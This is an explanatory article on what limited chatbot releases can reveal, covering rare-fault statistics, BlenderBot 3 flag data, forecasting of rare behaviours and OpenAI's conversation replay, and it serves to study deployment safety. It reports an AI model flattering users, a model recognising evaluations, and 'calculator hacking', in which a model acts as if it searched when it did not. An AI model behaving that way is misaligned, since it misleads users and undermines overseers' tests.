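The usual reply is that companies routinely test ordinary software on users. A shop tries two layouts of its website and keeps the one that sells more, and nobody expects it to get signed consent. Asking every time would mostly produce more notices that people click through without reading. Formal research also has lighter rules for low-risk work. The MIT committee exempted the conspiracy experiments from its requirements, and a Swiss ethics committee told Denecke and Gabarron that their survey needed no approval.

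The comparison with a shop's website holds for most changes to a chatbot, such as a faster model or a new button, which don't need an ethics committee. It fails when the change affects the advice itself. A shopper can see that a page is confusing and go elsewhere, but someone who receives a flattering answer about quitting a job has no similar sign of a problem and may like the product more because of the flattery. The advice can also affect a person's health or marriage. If a warning barely reduces the chatbot's influence, having seen it is a poor substitute for agreeing to take the risk.

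The AI Act generally requires informed consent for real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. A test can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. These rules do not normally apply to a general chatbot, which the Act treats as a product once the public can use it. Developers could still adopt similar rules for trials with volunteers, such as the "alpha" stage that OpenAI proposed in May 2025.

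Developers could also debrief users, as researchers do at the end of a study. OpenAI published two accounts of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but someone who had taken the praise seriously might never have seen them. The developer of a hosted chatbot can usually tell which conversations used a faulty version, and could add a short message to each one explaining the fault and suggesting that the user reconsider any important advice.

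## How much a limited release can reveal about a wide one

A small release may end before a rare fault appears. Suppose the fault occurs with the same probability p in every conversation, independently of the others. The chance that it appears in none of n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug once in 100,000 conversations, the fault has about a 10% chance of appearing in a preview with 10,000 conversations. In a million conversations, it would almost certainly appear, probably about ten times.

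The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how common a fault could be if nobody has seen it. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of n patients has a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, because a more common side effect would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975. If a preview of 10,000 conversations shows no fault, the rate could therefore still be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 cases in a billion conversations.

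| Conversations in the preview | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault | Highest rate still plausible if none appears | Cases that rate would cause in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

The true rate may be far below these limits. But a developer that relies on counting alone needs ten times as many conversations to lower the limit tenfold, so it has to expose many people to the risk of a fault before it can show that the fault is very rare.

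### What the formula leaves out

When a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions apply when a limited release of a chatbot reveals no problems.

If the developer notices only a share d of the faults that occur, its chance of learning about one falls to 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ. If users report one fault in 20, the developer would have only about a 39% chance of hearing about the dangerous dose in a million conversations, even though it would almost certainly appear. If nobody is looking for the fault, d is close to zero and a larger preview hardly helps. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had this problem because it counted users' liking for flattery as a success.

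A two-week preview, even with ten million users, provides no evidence about the effects of relying on a chatbot for six months. Conversation length also matters, as Microsoft found with Bing Chat. If a fault needs 20 exchanges to develop, 10,000 short conversations may be almost useless for finding it. Conversations are also not independent if the same 500 enthusiasts held all 10,000. If a fault mostly affects people who are lonely or ill, the number of such people in the preview matters more than the number of conversations.

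Early users can also differ from later ones. Someone who has found a way past the safeguards has good reason to wait for the full release before using it, because the developer might notice it during the preview and block it. Most of these problems make a chatbot look safer in a preview than it will be later, though volunteers who enjoy breaking new products can make it look less safe.

### What BlenderBot 3's users flagged

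Few developers have published enough data to check how much these problems matter. Meta did so with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022 and labelled a research demo. Users had to acknowledge that it could make untrue or offensive statements and promise not to provoke it deliberately.

BlenderBot 3 made offensive statements during its first weekend, and the controversy led Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, to defend the demo, as Fortune (2022) reported. In a note added to the launch post, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Pineau wrote that users had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's first 260,000 messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. The 0.11% amounts to fewer than 300 messages, which seems reassuring for a chatbot that was in the news for being offensive.

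A follow-up paper, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), covered a much larger set of about 2.76 million chatbot messages in 227,637 conversations up to mid-November. It reported that users had flagged about 2.2% of the messages: 1.04% as nonsensical, 0.85% as off topic, 0.10% as inappropriate and 0.21% for other reasons. The researchers then paid people to judge a sample of the messages, with three people rating each one and the majority deciding.

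They also separated ordinary conversations from hostile ones, in which a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. They called this threshold "relatively arbitrary". They estimated that about 30% of participants had tried to trick the chatbot or had sent it toxic messages, despite their promise.

| Share of the chatbot's messages | All conversations | Ordinary | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
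| Users flagged as inappropriate | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Paid reviewers judged inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Users flagged for any reason | 2.2% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Paid reviewers judged bad for any reason | 16.9% | 14.5% | 22.8% |

Reviewers found about 11 times as many inappropriate messages as users had flagged. They also rated 46% of the messages flagged as inappropriate as good, so many flags were wrong or at least disputed. Together, these figures suggest that users probably flagged no more than about one in 20 of the inappropriate messages as such. This estimate is rough because the reviewers saw only a few thousand of the messages and people disagree about what is offensive.

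The flagged rate did not rise and fall with the true rate. The chatbot was four times as likely to be inappropriate in hostile conversations, yet users flagged the same share of its messages. People who are trying to get a chatbot to say something offensive have little reason to complain when they succeed. A developer watching only the flags would have missed the difference. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports and advise against using them to estimate how common a side effect is.

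Meta had also run a small trial before the launch, using a limited advertising campaign to attract users. They flagged 0.16% of 9,197 messages from the largest version as rude or inappropriate, or about 15 messages, according to the technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022). That is too few to tell whether the rate differed from the 0.11% Pineau reported after the launch. But the trial had attracted far fewer hostile users. Xu and colleagues wrote that after the launch many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive, and they thought press coverage and social media had made a large difference. A quiet trial can't reproduce this, because part of the change in users comes from the launch's publicity.

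Even so, Meta learned a good deal from the public demo. The researchers used the conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. Reviewers judged 94.4% of its replies good and 0.4% inappropriate, compared with 85.3% and 1.3% for the original. That comparison used 213 conversations with harmless beginnings, so it is better evidence of improvement in ordinary chat than in conversations where users try to provoke bad replies. Meta also released more than 353,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, which let outsiders check its conclusions. The demo was therefore a better experiment than most products called experiments, although Meta did not say in its launch post what rate of offensive replies would have made it close the demo.

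### Forecasting faults that have not yet appeared

A developer might avoid exposing so many people if it could estimate the risk of a rare fault before the fault appears. Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Because a model's answers vary, a prompt that produced a safe reply in one test might produce a harmful reply once in a thousand or a million tries. That probability is much more informative than a single pass or fail.

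The researchers measure the probability of a harmful reply for each prompt in a small test set and track how it rises among the riskiest prompts. If the riskiest prompt in 100 typically produces a harmful reply once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 100,000, the probability has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to about 4.2 and then 3.5. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then produce a harmful reply about once in 3,000 tries. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it.

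They used the results to forecast three things:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest probability of a harmful reply to any single prompt.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each prompt gets one answer. It works like the basic formula, but lets every prompt have its own probability.

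To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the misuse tests of worst-query risk, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model too soon.

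A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is enough for a developer to judge whether to worry, but often not enough to decide whether a release is acceptable. If the forecast were one harmful reply in 100,000 conversations, the true rate could be one in 10,000 or one in a million. The experiments extrapolated by at most about a thousandfold, whereas going from a preview of 10,000 conversations to a billion is a hundred-thousandfold extrapolation. The researchers expect the method to extend that far but have not tested it.

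The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, so it does not cover attackers who change tactics or users who find a new purpose for the product. In most tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, because a developer can calculate this without generating millions of answers. A smaller experiment that counted a wider range of harmful replies also gave fairly accurate forecasts. But somebody has to choose which behaviour to measure, so the method could not have estimated how often a model would flatter users unless somebody had thought to test for it.

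*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to measure the probabilities. Its researchers alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful replies much more often, then correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered copy were 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful reply, each such reply would count as a thousandth of one. The developer needs far fewer samples, and no user sees the altered copy.

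### Replaying real conversations

The prompts in these experiments were artificial, and a model may recognise such prompts as tests. OpenAI has a method that uses real messages instead, replaying past conversations through an unreleased model. Its researchers published early work on the method in December 2025 and a full study in July 2026, in which Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases.

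Researchers checked how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. When asked to judge transcripts of its own work, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In conventional tests for dangerous behaviour, between 1.2% and 26.8% of the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation, compared with 0.018% in real use. The figures for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. A developer can trust a good result more if the model had little reason to suspect a test, although recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves better in one.

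Replay can also cover hundreds of thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to the new model's mistakes. That makes it a strong alternative to a public preview for faults that show up in a single reply. When a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, replay had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

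Replay was less successful at predicting exact rates. Before looking at data from GPT-5.4's public use, the researchers registered a prediction that replay would beat the assumption that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Overall it did not, although it did better for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed substantially, compared with only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed about the same. Replay is still useful, because a developer most needs a warning when something has changed.

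The largest error was in predicting what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the replay system and the real product, rather than from changes in what users asked. A preview of the real product would not have had those differences. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main difference it suspected.

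For unknown faults, the researchers set a more cautious limit than the rule of three. They assumed that their automated audit might miss a fault that appeared a few times in about 700,000 replies but would catch one that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out any new kind of fault more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. A billion replies could still contain more than 28,000 cases of a fault just below that limit. The evidence that the audit works is also limited. The main example is calculator hacking, a fairly common fault that the audit found when the researchers ran it retrospectively on an earlier model.

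Replay also can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had, and the study left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Independent researchers have difficulty repeating it because, as OpenAI acknowledges, often only the developer has the necessary data. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough for a rough outside check on a developer's figures.

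### What experts think of staged deployment

Researchers have also asked experts whether releasing a model in stages reduces risk. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 experts and received complete answers from 76. The experts rated 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical services, harm to democracy, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. Each also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

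One of the measures was staged release, in which a developer widens access as monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety. Several experts supported it because developers can find problems while they are small and have time to adapt their safeguards. They noted that other industries do the same. But staged release was not among the eight measures the researchers recommended as priorities, which included independent audits before release, risk assessments and the reporting of safety incidents.

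The experts' doubts largely matched the problems with the formula. Some risks emerge only with more users or more varied ones, and people planning serious misuse can wait for the full release. Staging also does little if the developer later publishes the model's weights. Individual experts worried that stages would be hard to define, that early access would be unequal, and that a first stage with few problems would create false confidence if it had not revealed a major risk.

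The survey is modest evidence. Only a quarter of those invited completed it, and just 8% of the respondents worked in industry. The researchers also told the experts to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and properly supervised. That assumption is generous, since most of the staged releases described so far were neither legally required nor supervised by outsiders. The survey also dealt with large-scale risks, where attackers who wait for the wide release matter most. Experts might have rated staged release more favourably for problems such as a chatbot inventing facts or flattering its users.

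### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can use a limited release as evidence about a wide one only if they know what the developer could have found as well as what it did find. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical chatbot that might encourage people to stop taking prescribed medicine.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Size, and how people joined | 600,000 conversations with 40,000 people, half of them recruited to match the expected users |
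| Duration | Three months, with 10,000 people taking part throughout |
| Faults sought | Encouraging a user to stop prescribed medicine without medical advice |
| Detection rate | Reviewers caught 50 of 100 such replies that the developer had secretly planted |
| Stopping rule, fixed beforehand | One confirmed case delays the next stage until the developer has fixed and retested the model |

If the reviewers found no real cases, the rule of three would put the highest plausible rate at 3 divided by 300,000, counting only half the conversations because the reviewers would have caught only half of any cases. That is 1 in 100,000 conversations, or 10,000 cases in a billion. If the developer relied on users' flags instead, and users flagged as few faults as BlenderBot 3's did, it would need about 6 million conversations to reach the same limit. Either way, the developer would have to say whether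 it considered 10,000 cases acceptable. The estimate would also depend on later users being similar to the preview's, so the developer should say how it recruited the preview's users.

A detection rate is probably the least familiar item on this list, but measuring one needn't be expensive. A company can plant known faults to test either human or automated reviewers. It can also, as Meta did, pay people to read a random sample, then compare their findings with users' flags. Planting is usually better for rare faults, because a random sample may not contain any.

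How strict the stopping rule should be is a matter of judgement. In the example, a fault that occurred once in a million conversations would still have about a 26% chance of delaying the release. That might be right for advice that could kill someone but excessive for a rude remark, where a developer could reasonably set the limit at ten or a hundred cases.

OpenAI's replay study comes closest to this standard. The researchers recorded their categories, measurement period and statistical tests in a public registry, and later corrected an error that had made their method look better than it was. But they registered a test of their forecasts and did not set a rate of misbehaviour that would have stopped GPT-5.4's release. They also revised the forecasts after the model was public, though before they looked at the results.

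Companies may reasonably worry that publishing the faults they are looking for would help people get around a safeguard. A developer could give the details of those faults to an independent evaluator before the preview and publish them later. This worry is a much weaker reason for secrecy about flattery, invented facts or bad medical advice, because users who know about these faults are more likely to notice and report them.
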